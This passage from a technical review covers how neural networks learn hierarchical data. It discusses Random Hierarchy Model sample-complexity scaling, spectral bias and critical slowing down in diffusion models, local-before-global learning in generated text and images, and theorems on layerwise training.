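|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 4,096 |

The derivation covers level 2 and above. For level 1, Favero and colleagues give a direct estimate of about v·m, or 64, because the model only has to encounter each of the 64 legal pairs. The figure of 256 comes from extending the general formula down to level 1 and is best read as a rough upper estimate.

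Favero and colleagues' models learned each level, lowest first, at training set sizes consistent with m^(ℓ+1). For grammars with two levels, they also measured P*, the training set size at which half of the generated strings obeyed the top-level rules. P* grew roughly as m³, as predicted.

They compared the U-Net with an algorithm that involves no neural network. It measures how each group of symbols correlates with the first letter, clusters the groups with k-means, and repeats this one level up. For both two and three levels, it needed a number of examples proportional to m^(L+1). A version that used the whole first pair instead of the first letter needed fewer examples, and its results were closer to the U-Net's. The network therefore probably uses correlations with several letters at once.

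When the network was trained on few examples, only nearby letters in its generated strings were correlated. The range of the correlations grew with P, and at about 100,000 examples it approached the range in the grammar itself. Only the encoder blocks merged synonyms. The decoder blocks gradually became sensitive to the differences between synonyms again, because the decoder has to output particular letters, not just the symbols they stand for.

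As in classification, a single gradient step can pick up these correlations. Favero and colleagues took a linear model that predicts a letter from the group of s letters before it, and initialised it to predict each letter's overall frequency. One gradient step changes each weight by the learning rate times the measured correlation between the corresponding group and letter. With many more than v·m³/(1 − f) examples, synonyms therefore end up with nearly equal weights. Like the calculation for labels, this covers only one layer.

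### Are training steps proportional to examples?

In their later work on early stopping, Favero and colleagues state a rule for training time. If the training set is large enough to learn level ℓ, the number of steps this takes is proportional to the number of examples it requires:

τ*_ℓ ∝ P*_ℓ.

Part of the evidence comes from a grammar with the same v, m, L and s as the running example, where P*_3 ≈ 4,096. For a model trained on 4,096 strings and another trained on 16,384, fewer than 15% of the generated strings broke a rule once training had passed about 4,096 steps. The training time needed therefore seems to depend on the grammar, not on how many examples are available beyond the minimum.

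They also tracked the errors at each level in a grammar with v = 16, m = 3 and L = 5, using 1,024 training strings. The formula gives P*_ℓ ≈ 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 for the five levels, so this training set is large enough only for the lowest two. The errors at these two levels fell at different times, consistent with the rule. The errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only when the model began to copy its training strings.

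Favero and colleagues present the rule as an observed match and do not derive it. With fresh data, it follows from the sample complexity, because every step uses the same number of new strings. The runs on fixed training sets are more informative, but their evidence for proportionality across levels comes from only a few levels. The match of about one step per example is also partly a coincidence, since a smaller learning rate would normally increase the number of steps without changing P*_ℓ.

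Gradient descent does not always keep training time proportional to the number of examples, either. For the multi-index targets that Defilippis and colleagues studied, the number of examples needed grows faster from one feature to the next than the training time does. If the number of steps on the RHM is proportional to the number of examples, a theory of the dynamics has to explain why.

### When some rules are rarer than others

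In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, added this to the RHM by making the rules at one level unequally likely. The k-th most common of a symbol's m rules has probability

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)),

where a larger a makes the common rules more dominant.

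Suppose a = 1 and the unequal rules are at level 1. In the running example, the four rules of each symbol then have probabilities of about 70%, 18%, 8% and 4%. In the first step of next-token prediction, the network memorises the legal pairs. It needs about v/p_1 ≈ 23 examples to learn the most common pairs and about v/p_4 ≈ 364 to learn the rarest, compared with 64 for all pairs when the rules are equally likely. The first step in the loss therefore becomes a gradual slope.

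For pairs whose common ancestor with the last letter is at level ℓ ≥ 2, the number of examples needed is

P_{ℓ,k} ≈ v m^(2ℓ−3) / ((1 − f) · p_k · Σ_j p_j²).

At level 2, a network needs about 230 examples to detect the most common pairs and 3,700 to detect the rarest. At level 3, the range is 3,700 to 58,000. The two ranges just meet here, but for a > 1 they would overlap, so a network could detect common pairs far from the last letter before rare ones close to it. The levels would then still be learned in order for pairs of equal frequency, but not for the grammar as a whole.

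The range still shifts by m² from one level to the next, so unequal frequencies should not change the overall power law. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this with four-layer transformers, whose excess loss fell with the same exponent whether all the rules were equally likely, some were rarer, or each level-1 symbol had only one rule in use.

In classification, by contrast, the frequencies determine the exponent. Once P is well above v·m^(L−1), the error falls as P^(−a/(1+a)), whereas equally likely rules would give a single sharp drop. Petrini expected this blurring for data with rare symbols. Next-token prediction differs because the levels are learned one after another, which already spreads the improvement over a wide range of training set sizes.

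### Predicting hidden symbols instead of letters

Higher levels need more examples in next-token prediction and diffusion because the target is always a letter, and higher-level symbols are further from the letters in the tree. A network could avoid this by predicting its own internal representations. Once it represents the level-1 symbols, it can predict them from their neighbours, and the symbols are then no further from the target than the letters were.

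Korchinski and colleagues analysed this idea with a clustering algorithm:

1. For each group of s symbols, measure how often each symbol appears in a neighbouring group at the same level. The two groups must have different parents but the same grandparent.
2. Sort the groups into v clusters with matching frequencies. Each cluster stands for one symbol at the next level.
3. Replace every group with its cluster, and repeat.

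Learning every level then takes about v·m³ examples. In the running example this is 1,024, whereas a diffusion model needs 4,096 to learn the whole grammar. With five levels, the first figure would still be 1,024, but the diffusion model would need 65,536.

They proved this result, up to logarithmic factors, for grammars in which all legal groups are about equally common and different symbols have clearly different neighbours. The proof also assumes that small errors in the frequencies do not disrupt the clustering. The algorithm recovers all the hidden symbols except the top one, because unlabelled data contain no information about which of the highest-level groups belong to the same top symbol.

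Neural networks trained by gradient descent can achieve the same scaling. Korchinski and colleagues built a stack of modules, each of which predicts neighbouring symbols and then clusters its own predictions. The number of examples it needed grew as m to the power of about 2.9, close to the predicted 3, and did not change as L increased from 3 to 7.

The exponent was about 2.8 for data2vec, an existing method with no separate modules for different levels. In data2vec, a student network receives a string with some letters masked and predicts the internal representations of a teacher network, which receives the whole string. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The exponent was L + 1 for the transformers that predicted the masked letters themselves.

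In next-token prediction and diffusion, lower levels need less data than higher ones and are also learned earlier in training. In latent prediction, every level needs a training set of about the same size, so there is no range of P in which a network can learn the lower levels but not the higher ones. According to Korchinski and colleagues' explanation of data2vec, however, the levels are still learned one at a time during training. The student first learns the level-1 symbols from masked letters. These symbols then enter the teacher's representations and become targets, which lets the student learn level 2, and so on. The explanation assumes that the teacher is fixed during each phase, whereas the real teacher changes at every step. Korchinski and colleagues argue that the same sequence occurs if the teacher lags behind the student by at least the time it takes to learn one level.

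## Do networks trained on real text and images learn local structure first?

Models that generate or complete RHM strings learn the lowest level first. If real text and images have a similar hierarchy, networks trained on them should get small parts right before large ones. Theories that describe data only through its covariance predict the opposite, that networks learn coarse structure spanning the whole image first and fine detail last.

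The first, more familiar expectation is that a network learns the simple features found in its lower layers earlier in training. Theodosis describes this as a general tendency in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*.

### Why covariance puts coarse structure first

The covariance of a set of images measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together in brightness. Like the correlation matrix of a linear network, it splits into modes. Each mode is a pattern across the whole image, and its variance λ measures how much the images differ along that pattern. In pictures of faces, the highest-variance modes capture coarse variations in shape, and the lowest-variance modes capture fine texture.

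Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, analyze a diffusion model with a linear denoiser. The denoiser receives an image with added noise of variance σ² and must output the clean image. Its squared error depends on the data only through the mean and covariance, so it can't learn anything else about the data. The best linear denoiser multiplies each mode (an eigenvector of the covariance) by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the data's variance along that mode. This mostly preserves modes with variance well above σ² and suppresses those with variance well below it.

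With a single layer, the weights for each mode approach this value at a rate proportional to λ + σ². Generating an image combines the denoisers for many noise levels. Wang and Pehlevan found that the training time needed for generated images to have the right variance along a mode is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. Theorists call this faster learning of high-variance modes spectral bias. It could explain why generated pictures often have a plausible layout but wrong details, such as malformed finger joints.

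The law also held in Wang and Pehlevan's experiments with nonlinear U-Nets made of fully connected layers. But in convolutional U-Nets, a standard choice for image diffusion, many modes emerged quickly and almost at the same time, which they attribute to the local filters.

### Critical slowing down

The gap between coarse and fine modes is largest in data with correlations at every distance. Physical systems have such correlations at certain phase transitions, such as the one where a heated magnet loses its magnetisation. Ordinary simulations of these systems become very slow as the system grows, which is called critical slowing down. In *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models*, Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues (2026) asked whether diffusion models avoid this problem.

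The data come from a Gaussian system whose modes are waves. At the critical point, a wave with wavenumber k has variance c = 1/k², so long waves (small k) have the most variance. The network learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change makes a noisy sample more probable. When there is little noise, the correct weight for each mode is 1/c.

With one linear layer and learning rate η, the error in each mode shrinks as e^(−ηct), so the layer again learns long waves first. The learning rate must stay below 2/c for the longest wave, or that wave's weight diverges, and this limit slows all the other modes. On a grid with R sites along each side, the longest wave has k = 2π/R and the shortest, along one side, has k = π. Even at the highest stable learning rate, the shortest wave needs about R²/8 steps, which is 32 for R = 16 and 2,048 for R = 128. Simulation time also grows as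 R², so the diffusion model has the same problem.

A second linear layer largely removes it. If the layers start out equal, the product u of their weights for a mode follows

du/dt = 2ηu(1 − cu).

While u is small, the bracket is close to 1 and every mode grows at the same rate. Growth stops at u = 1/c, and the network has half-learned the mode at

t_half = ln(1/(cu_0) − 1) / (2η),

where u_0 is the starting value. High-variance modes still come first, because their final weights are smaller, but the variance now enters only through a logarithm. The table compares the slowest and fastest modes, with each layer's starting weights equal to 1/R.

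| Sites per side | Slowest ÷ fastest, one layer | Slowest ÷ fastest, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 3.3 |

With these small starting weights, the learning rate no longer has to shrink as R grows, and the total training time grows only as log R. In experiments, Del Bono and colleagues increased training from 175 epochs at R = 16 to 250 at R = 128, and the generated samples had the correct physical statistics at every size. Adding more layers does not reduce training time further. If all the layers start equal, it grows as R^(2/3) for three layers and as R for four.

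Adding a second layer spread the learning times apart in the linear networks with whitened inputs, but here it brings them together, because the inputs now have unequal variances that already separate the modes in a one-layer network. The learning times also depend on what the network outputs. In Wang and Pehlevan's two-layer model, which outputs the clean image instead of the score, the growth rate of each mode is still proportional to λ. The covariance therefore causes all these linear models to learn coarse modes before fine ones, but it does not by itself determine how much later they learn the fine ones.

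### An early Gaussian phase

Practical denoisers are nonlinear and could use more than the covariance from the start. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) checked whether they do by training a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and regularly testing it on clones of the data set. The clones were random Gaussian images with either the same mean as the real pictures or the same mean and covariance. Clones that match both have the right correlation between every pair of pixels, but no objects or sharp edges.

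For about the first 1,000 steps, the network removed noise equally well from the real pictures and from the clones with matching covariance. After that, its loss was lower on the real pictures than on the clones, so it had begun to use statistics that involve more than two pixels at a time. The same sequence appeared on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

Bardone and colleagues explained the delay with a simple model. Its inputs have extra variance along one direction. Along another, their variance is ordinary but their distribution is non-Gaussian. A denoiser with one hidden neuron needs about d examples to find the first direction, where d is the input's dimension, and at least about d³ to find the second. The number of examples needed also grows as d³ when a single neuron learns a target with information exponent 4. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated,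 finding the first direction helps the denoiser find the second, and about d examples are enough for both. Staircase functions are easier to learn for a similar reason.

This is good evidence that networks learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, but not that they learn global structure before local structure, because the covariance covers pairs of neighbouring pixels as well as distant ones.

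### Coherence in generated text and images

Favero and colleagues tested the prediction that networks learn local structure first by sampling from two diffusion models at different stages of training. The text model was a 12-layer transformer with about 165 million parameters. They trained it to fill in masked tokens, using one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages totaling about 10 billion tokens.

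After training on 100 million tokens, the model's output was a jumble ("highly weapons batch floor despite"). After a billion, it produced plausible short phrases but no coherent sentences. After 10 billion, its grammar was mostly correct over longer passages, but a sentence could still change topic from a winter walk to a football match against Juventus.

To measure how far this coherence extended, Favero and colleagues calculated the correlation between generated tokens at each distance, as they had for RHM strings. They combined the values for all pairs of vocabulary tokens into one number per distance. The correlations were no larger than sampling noise until the model had trained on about 70 million tokens, and then rose above the noise at longer and longer distances.

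Short-range correlations are the strongest, so by this measure they would rise above the noise first even if the model learned all distances at the same pace. In a second test, which avoids much of this problem, Favero and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B, a separate language model, predict tokens in the generated text from contexts of different lengths. If a text is coherent over only 20 tokens, for example, a longer context does not improve the predictions. With short contexts, the generated text was close to real text in predictability. Beyond a certain length, more context stopped improving the predictions, and this length grew with training.

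The image model was a U-Net with about 120 million parameters, trained for 10 epochs on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet pictures. Favero and colleagues compared the activations that generated and real pictures produced in ResNet-18, a trained image classifier whose early layers respond to small local features and deep layers to more global ones. The difference between the two sets levelled off first in the early layers, then in successively deeper ones.

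The image result is weaker evidence than the text result that networks learn local structure first. A classifier computes its deep features from its early ones, so pictures with the wrong early features will usually have the wrong deep features too. Convolution could also favour local structure whatever the data. The text model is a transformer without local filters, so convolution cannot explain its growing coherence.

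The generated images themselves progressed less neatly from local to global structure, because broad regions of colour, which are global, appeared before well-formed parts. The model first produced textures, then broad regions of colour and vague shapes. By 10,000 steps it produced object-like parts, and coherent scenes came only later.

In both experiments, the model was still seeing new data at the stages described here, except for the latest pictures. The results therefore do not separate the effect of training time from that of training set size.

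### Do the two orders concern the same quantity?

In his thesis, Favero argues that covariance alone cannot explain a local-to-global order. He compares the RHM with Gaussian random fields, which are random patterns whose statistics are fully determined by their mean and covariance. Such a field can have the same pairwise correlations as the RHM, but it lacks the higher-order correlations that come from hidden symbols. A network trained on it therefore has no synonyms to group, and spectral bias makes the network learn the global modes first.

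Favero also compares how data behave in diffusion models that have finished training. When a model adds noise to a sample and then removes it, some parts of the sample change together. In the RHM, the distance over which parts change together peaks at an intermediate amount of noise, while in a Gaussian field it keeps growing with the noise. Real data show the peak, which supports the idea that they are hierarchical but doesn't show the order in which networks learn the levels.

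"Global" means something different in each of the two theories, so the contrast between them is less direct than it seems. In a long row of pixels where the correlation between two pixels at distance r is 0.9^r, the longest wave has a variance of about 19 and the shortest about 0.053. By the 1/λ law, a linear model learns the longest wave about 360 times sooner than the shortest.

The correlation between two pixels at distance r is 0.9^r, and the noise in measuring it from P examples is about 1/√P, so a learner needs roughly 1/0.9^(2r) examples to detect it. This is 1 or 2 examples for neighbours, 8 at a distance of 10, and 38,000 at a distance of 50. With the same covariance, a learner therefore picks up global waves before local ones as training time increases, but detects correlations between nearby pixels before distant ones as the training set grows.

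A low-frequency mode is also different from a high-level part. A single weighted sum can compute whether the top half of a picture is brighter than the bottom half, even though this is a global property. Whether the shapes in a picture form a dog depends on combinations of smaller combinations. A network could learn the brightness difference early and the dog late, as the ImageNet samples suggest. Favero's argument is convincing for global structure like the dog, which the covariance does not describe. It is weaker for the growing range of correlations in text, which a theory based on pairwise correlations can also predict.

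### Predicting the learning curve from text statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, developed such a theory for next-token prediction. It needs no grammar, only two numbers measured on real text:

- β describes how quickly correlations weaken with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
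- γ describes how much a longer context helps. The lowest possible loss with a context of n tokens approaches its limit for unlimited context as n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, the noise in the correlations is about 1/√P. A network can therefore detect correlations up to a distance n* at which n*^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), or

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

If the network makes good use of all the tokens within this distance, the excess loss is about n*^(−γ), so

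excess loss ≈ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The measurements came from TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Growth in n* with 10 times the data | Excess loss left with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.7 times | 65% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.4 times | 72% |

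Cagnetta and colleagues could obtain β by counting tokens, but they estimated γ from the losses of trained models because there are far too many possible contexts to find it by counting. Different architectures gave similar values of γ. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch agreed with the predicted exponents on both data sets.

A stricter test is to compare the loss curves for different context lengths. The theory implies that a context of n tokens becomes useful at a training set size P proportional to n^(2β). When Cagnetta and colleagues measured P in units of n^(2β) and multiplied each loss by n^γ, the curves for different n nearly coincided. This is strong evidence that more data mainly lets a network use longer contexts, at least up to the few tens of tokens that their largest training sets made usable. Each point on these curves came from a separate network, so the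 curves show the order in which context lengths become useful as P grows, not the order within a single training run.

The covariance between tokens is thus enough to predict when each distance becomes useful, but it does not explain how a network learns to use those tokens without seeing every possible combination of them. The theory assumes that networks learn this quickly, and the measured losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens support that assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which cannot efficiently learn even simple hierarchical grammars. Hierarchy may therefore matter more for how well a network uses a given context than for the order in which longer contexts become useful.

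Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, built the hierarchy into the model. An ordinary n-gram model predicts each token from the previous n − 1 tokens, usually by counting. Their "tree-grams" instead combine neighbouring positions, level by level, in a tree whose height grows as log n. On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the lowest possible loss up to about n = 8, well ahead of earlier n-gram methods, but fell behind deep transformers at longer contexts. Das and colleagues note that imperfect training methods could explain this gap.

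Tree-grams generated text that was coherent at the level of words for n = 3 and at the level of sentences for n = 32. Favero and colleagues' samples showed a similar progression, but the experimenters set each tree-gram's range in advance. A limited range is therefore enough to make text only locally coherent, whatever the reason for the limit.

### Shallow syntax before deep syntax

In real language, the distance between words is only a rough guide to level in the hierarchy, because neighbouring words can belong to different clauses and distant words to the same one. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, avoided this problem by using artificial text with known parse trees. Each document is divided into segments, then sentences, then subjects, verbs and objects. As in real text, a few words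 are much more common than the rest, and these common words vary from document to document.

By about 4,000 training steps, the model had learned which tokens the syntax allowed next. To look for deeper structure, Rohweder and colleagues used a probe, a linear map applied to the model's activations. They trained it to make the distance between two words match their distance in the parse tree. The probe became accurate only later in the model's training. In layers 5 to 10, it eventually recovered about 90% of the tree's connections. The loss fell sharply at about the time of each change.

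This is evidence that the model learns shallow syntax before deep syntax, though the two stages were measured differently. The model might use deeper structure for some time before a linear probe can recover it. Rohweder and colleagues also cite Schulz and colleagues (2025), who found, by contrast, that transformers trained on artificial grammars improved on the components of the grammar in parallel.

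Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the grammars. According to *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), transformers learn dense random grammars one level at a time but learn sparse ones in a single step. When networks with one and two attention blocks were compared on the same grammars, the second block helped only with the dense ones, where the network had to combine two hidden symbols. Data can therefore be hierarchical even if a network learns them without visible stages.

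Stages can also occur when the tree varies from string to string. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies this case with GPT-2-style transformers and the grammars of Parley and colleagues, in which parts have two or three symbols. It compares the learning stages with the network's representations of hidden symbols, but does not establish how the transformer encodes those symbols.

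### A test on a single dataset

None of these experiments measures both orders in the same training run, but an extension of the clone test of Bardone and colleagues could. For images, the new clones would keep all the statistics of small patches, say 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, but only the covariance at larger distances. A network that uses only these statistics would do equally well on the clones and the real images. If a network's loss on real images fell below its loss on the 4-pixel clones first, then the 8-pixel clones and then the 16-pixel clones, it would be learning higher-order structure from small to large scales. At the same checkpoints, the variance of the generated images at each spatial frequency would show whether the network learned coarse modes before fine ones.

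For text, tree-grams could supply the clones, at least up to n = 8, where they closely match the statistics of real text.

Two controls would help to identify the cause. One is to train a second network only on Gaussian clones and compare its samples with the clones inside ResNet-18. If the two still matched in the early layers before the deep ones, that order would not be evidence of hierarchy in the data. The other is to run every test with and without convolution, at several fixed training set sizes, to separate the effects of architecture, P and τ.

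The hierarchical account would be weakened if, in data known to have a dense hierarchy, the loss on real pictures fell below the loss on all the patch clones at the same moment. The spectral bias account would be weakened if networks got fine frequencies right as early as coarse ones, which is roughly what Wang and Pehlevan found in convolutional U-Nets. If networks learned coarse frequencies before fine ones and small patches before large ones, both accounts would be right, each about a different property of the same images.

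## Can a deep network be trained one layer at a time, lowest first?

In ordinary training, every layer learns from an input that keeps shifting, because the layers below it are learning too. Layerwise training avoids this by training layer 1, freezing it, training layer 2 on its output, and so on upwards. Each layer then has a much simpler task, often a regression with a single best solution, and theorists can prove that gradient descent finds it. They still have to show that a layer trained without the layers above it learns the features those layers will need.

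### A theorem for the Random Hierarchy Model

Ren and colleagues proved that, for classification on the RHM, a convolutional network with L layers trained one layer at a time learns the grammar from about m^((1+o(1))L) strings in a polynomial number of gradient steps. The o(1) term approaches zero as the strings get longer, so the growth matches the m^L that Cagnetta and colleagues had conjectured. The network receives only strings and their classes, never the hidden symbols, but its patches match the grammar's groups of s symbols.

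Each layer processes a group in three steps:

1. It joins the codes of the s symbols into one list and passes the list through a fixed nonlinear map, made of sines and cosines of random weighted sums.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix W, the only part that changes during training.
3. It divides the output by the sum of its entries, so that they add up to 1.

Ren and colleagues train layer 1 without the layers above it. They fit W to predict the class from the first group of letters alone, using least squares with a penalty on large weights. The best prediction is the list of class probabilities for that group. In the three-class grammar with uneven rules, this list is (2/3, 1/3, 0) for "a a", "b c" and "c b", which all stand for the symbol 1. The list can serve as a code for the symbol, although layer 1 never recovers the symbol itself.

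The rules are the same in every position, so the trained layer can encode every group in the string. Layer 2 then learns the same way from the first group of codes. At the top, a single group covers the whole string, and its class probabilities give the answer.

As before, each rule between a group and the class multiplies the number of examples needed by m. Level 1 therefore takes most of the data (88% when m = 8 and L = 3).

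The proof assumes that groups that are not synonyms have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules very probably satisfy this assumption if every symbol is equally common in the first position of a group, and if v, m and s grow as the logarithm of the string length. The full bound also contains logarithms, unspecified constants and a factor of v²m²sL, which is 24,576 for v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. The theorem therefore describes how the number of examples grows with string length, but does not predict how many a small grammar needs.

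### Conditions for chaining the layers

Ren and colleagues prove a result for one layer at a time and then link the results, an approach they call shallow-to-deep chaining. They give three conditions under which they expect it to work for other hierarchical tasks.

Training a deep network one layer at a time, lowest first, requires the output to correlate with the lower-level parts, so that layer 1 can learn something before the higher layers have learned anything. Parity-like grammars don't meet this condition.

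The signal from the output also has to lead layer 1 to learn only its own level. If the layer also fits part of the higher-level structure, its features will be slightly wrong, and later training cannot correct them once the layer is frozen. In the RHM, synonyms have exactly the same class probabilities, so a perfect fit to the class cannot separate them. Whether layer 1 fits higher-level structure depends on the network as well as the data, because limiting what a single layer can compute may keep it from fitting too much.

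Finally, the features have to be identifiable, which means fitting the output must produce features the next layer can use. In the RHM, this requires different symbols to have different class probabilities, but the particular code for each symbol doesn't matter.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For a task where layerwise training fails, Ren and colleagues point to *Backward Feature Correction* (2020).

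### Why errors do not grow from layer to layer

Layer 1 estimates class probabilities from a finite sample, so its codes contain errors. If every layer multiplied the errors of the one below, a deep network would need extremely accurate lower layers. The nonlinear map at the start of each layer prevents this. If h and h′ are the joined codes of two groups, the similarity between the map's outputs (their inner product) is about

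exp(−‖h − h′‖² / (2r²)),

where r is a width that the experimenter chooses.

In the three-class grammar, the codes for the symbols 1 and 2 are (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which are 0.47 apart. Suppose that errors move the codes of synonyms up to 0.02 apart, and that r = 0.15. The map then sends two versions of the same pair of symbols to nearly the same vector, with a similarity of at least 0.98, and sends pairs that differ in at least one symbol to nearly perpendicular vectors, with a similarity of at most 0.02.

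Layer 2 then estimates its own class probabilities directly from the labels, so its accuracy depends mainly on the number of examples used to train it. The accuracy required of layer 1 depends only on the logarithm of the accuracy required of layer 2. The requirements on the lower layers therefore don't multiply as the network gets deeper.

### Which features does a layer learn first?

Ren and colleagues fit all the groups at one level in a single regression, so their theorem gives no order for learning the features within a layer. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) derives such an order from the early steps of gradient descent.

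Consider one neuron with incoming weights w. Let z_i be the output of the frozen layer below for example i, and y_i the label, shifted so that the labels average zero. If all the weights start very small, the network's output is close to zero and its error on each example is about y_i. A gradient step therefore changes w by

Δw ≈ ηb · (1/P) Σ_i y_i σ′(w·z_i) z_i,

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and b is the combined weight of all the paths from this neuron to the output. Because w is small, we can replace σ′(w·z_i) by σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·z_i), which gives

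Δw ≈ ηb [σ′(0) u + σ″(0) C w],

u = (1/P) Σ_i y_i z_i, C = (1/P) Σ_i y_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The vector u is the direction most strongly correlated with the label, and it pushes all the neurons along the same line. The matrix C resembles a covariance matrix, except that each example counts in proportion to its label. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, the second term by itself makes the weight along v grow as

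exp(cλt), with c = bσ″(0) and t = ητ.

The constant c is positive for some neurons and negative for others. Directions with large positive λ grow in neurons with positive c, and directions with large negative λ grow in neurons with negative c, so across the layer the directions with the largest |λ| grow most.

The eigenvalue λ is the average of y(v·z)², which measures how differently the feature v·z varies in the two classes. The table gives three invented features for a data set with equal numbers of animals (y = 1) and vehicles (y = −1). Each feature averages zero in both classes.

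| Variance in animals | Variance in vehicles | λ | Growth by t = 4, if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 55 times |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | None |

The last feature varies the most but does not grow, because its variance carries no information about the class. In contrast, Wang and Pehlevan's linear diffusion models, which are trained without labels, learn high-variance features first.

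### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi and colleagues turn this preference into an algorithm that needs no gradient descent on the hidden layers. For each layer in turn, it does the following:

1. Compute u and C from the current representation.
2. Keep u and the eigenvectors of C with the largest |λ|, and discard all other directions.
3. Pass the remaining features through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function to produce the next representation.

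A linear or logistic fit to the last representation gives the output. "Low-degree" refers to u and C, which detect only features whose value or square correlates with the label.

The nonlinear step lets the next layer detect structure that was previously hidden. Let the inputs be many random values of ±1, and take the target

y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.

With unlimited data, the only nonzero entries of C are those linking x_1 with x_2 and x_3 with x_4. The algorithm therefore keeps x_1 + x_2, x_1 − x_2, x_3 + x_4 and x_3 − x_4, and drops the remaining inputs. A nonlinear function of these sums and differences can produce the products h_1 = x_1x_2 and h_2 = x_3x_4. The last term of the target has degree four in the inputs, but it equals h_1h_2, which has degree two in h_1 and h_2, so the next layer's C can detect it. If the target were x_1x_2x_3x_4 alone, the first C would be zero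 and the algorithm would find nothing.

In a finite training set, a feature also has to stand out from noise. Up to a scale factor, the noise in the eigenvalues is at most about √(D/P), where P is the number of training examples and D is the effective dimension of the representation. D is roughly the number of directions in which the representation still varies appreciably after the features already found are removed. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to D/λ², while the growth time is proportional to 1/|λ|. For a fixed D, halving |λ| doubles the growth time but quadruples the number of examples needed. The multi-index targets of Defilippis and colleagues showed the same difference in spacing.

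The theorem behind the algorithm is much weaker than the exponential formula suggests. It covers a period of training so short that the total change due to C is small even relative to the starting weights, so exp(cλt) is still close to 1. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that this early preference can explain what a network learns later. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinear function, but most of their experiments use ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero.

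### Comparison with gradient descent on CIFAR-10

To test the hypothesis, Dandi and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or vehicles. They used training sets of 100 to 50,000 pictures and compared the algorithm with fully connected and convolutional networks of similar size, stopping gradient descent after different numbers of steps.

The algorithm matched or beat gradient descent with few pictures or few training steps, but gradient descent overtook it with more of both. Joint training overtook it with less data and fewer steps than layerwise training did. The algorithm therefore finds useful features, but similar accuracy does not show that gradient descent finds the same ones. The first-layer filters are more specific evidence, because the convolutional version of the algorithm produced colour and edge detectors like those that trained networks learn.

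In a separate experiment, Dandi and colleagues tested the formula for the number of examples. They computed reference eigenvectors from all 60,000 pictures, then repeated the calculation on random subsets of different sizes. The leading eigenvectors began to match their references close to the predicted training set sizes, in roughly the predicted order. This supports the noise estimate for the algorithm, but does not show when a network trained by gradient descent learns these features.

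### How each layer shrinks the problem

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets whose effective dimension, here the number of variables a learner still has to deal with, falls from layer to layer. They start with d independent Gaussian inputs and build the answer in three steps:

1. Form d^ε weighted sums of the inputs along perpendicular directions, where ε is between 0 and 1.
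2. Apply a polynomial of degree k to each sum, and combine the results into one number h.
3. Apply a function g, so that the answer is y = g(h).

For d = 10,000, ε = ½, g = tanh and a polynomial made up of the quadratic and cubic Hermite components, the effective dimension falls from 10,000 to 100 to 1. The table shows what different learners can achieve, leaving out constant factors.

| Learner | With 10⁶ examples | With 10⁸ examples | With 10¹² examples |
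|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Nothing | Quadratic part | Quadratic and cubic parts |
| Two-layer network | The 100 directions and a cubic approximation | No major change | Approximation of degree 6 |
| Three-layer network | The whole target | The whole target | The whole target |

A kernel method has to fit polynomials in all 10,000 inputs, so even the quadratic part takes 10,000² examples. A network that learns features first finds the 100 directions, which takes about a million examples because each direction has 10,000 weights. Fitting a cubic function of 100 variables takes another 100³, or one million. A two-layer network then has to approximate tanh by polynomials in the 100 variables, and the next useful component has degree 6. A three-layer network can represent h in its second layer, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit.

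In this example, both hidden stages become learnable at the same training set size. With a polynomial of degree 2, learning h would take only 100² = 10,000 examples, but the network would still need a million to find the directions. With degree 4, learning h would take 100⁴ = 10⁸ examples, so the two stages would become learnable at different training set sizes. Levels appear together as P grows when the lowest one needs the most data, as in RHM classification.

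Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result for a procedure that trains the layers in order, lowest first. They train the first layer on fresh batches while keeping each neuron's weight vector at length 1. They then reset the second layer and give it a single large gradient step, rescaled using the correlations between that layer's inputs. Finally, they fit the output weights by regression. The theorem also requires g to have a linear component and the polynomial a quadratic one, which rules out parity-like targets.

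For targets with more levels, they proved only that if the network already represents one level's features perfectly, a single rescaled step recovers a feature of the next level. Unlike Ren and colleagues, they did not chain these steps together, so the result does not show that a deep network can learn all the levels from scratch.

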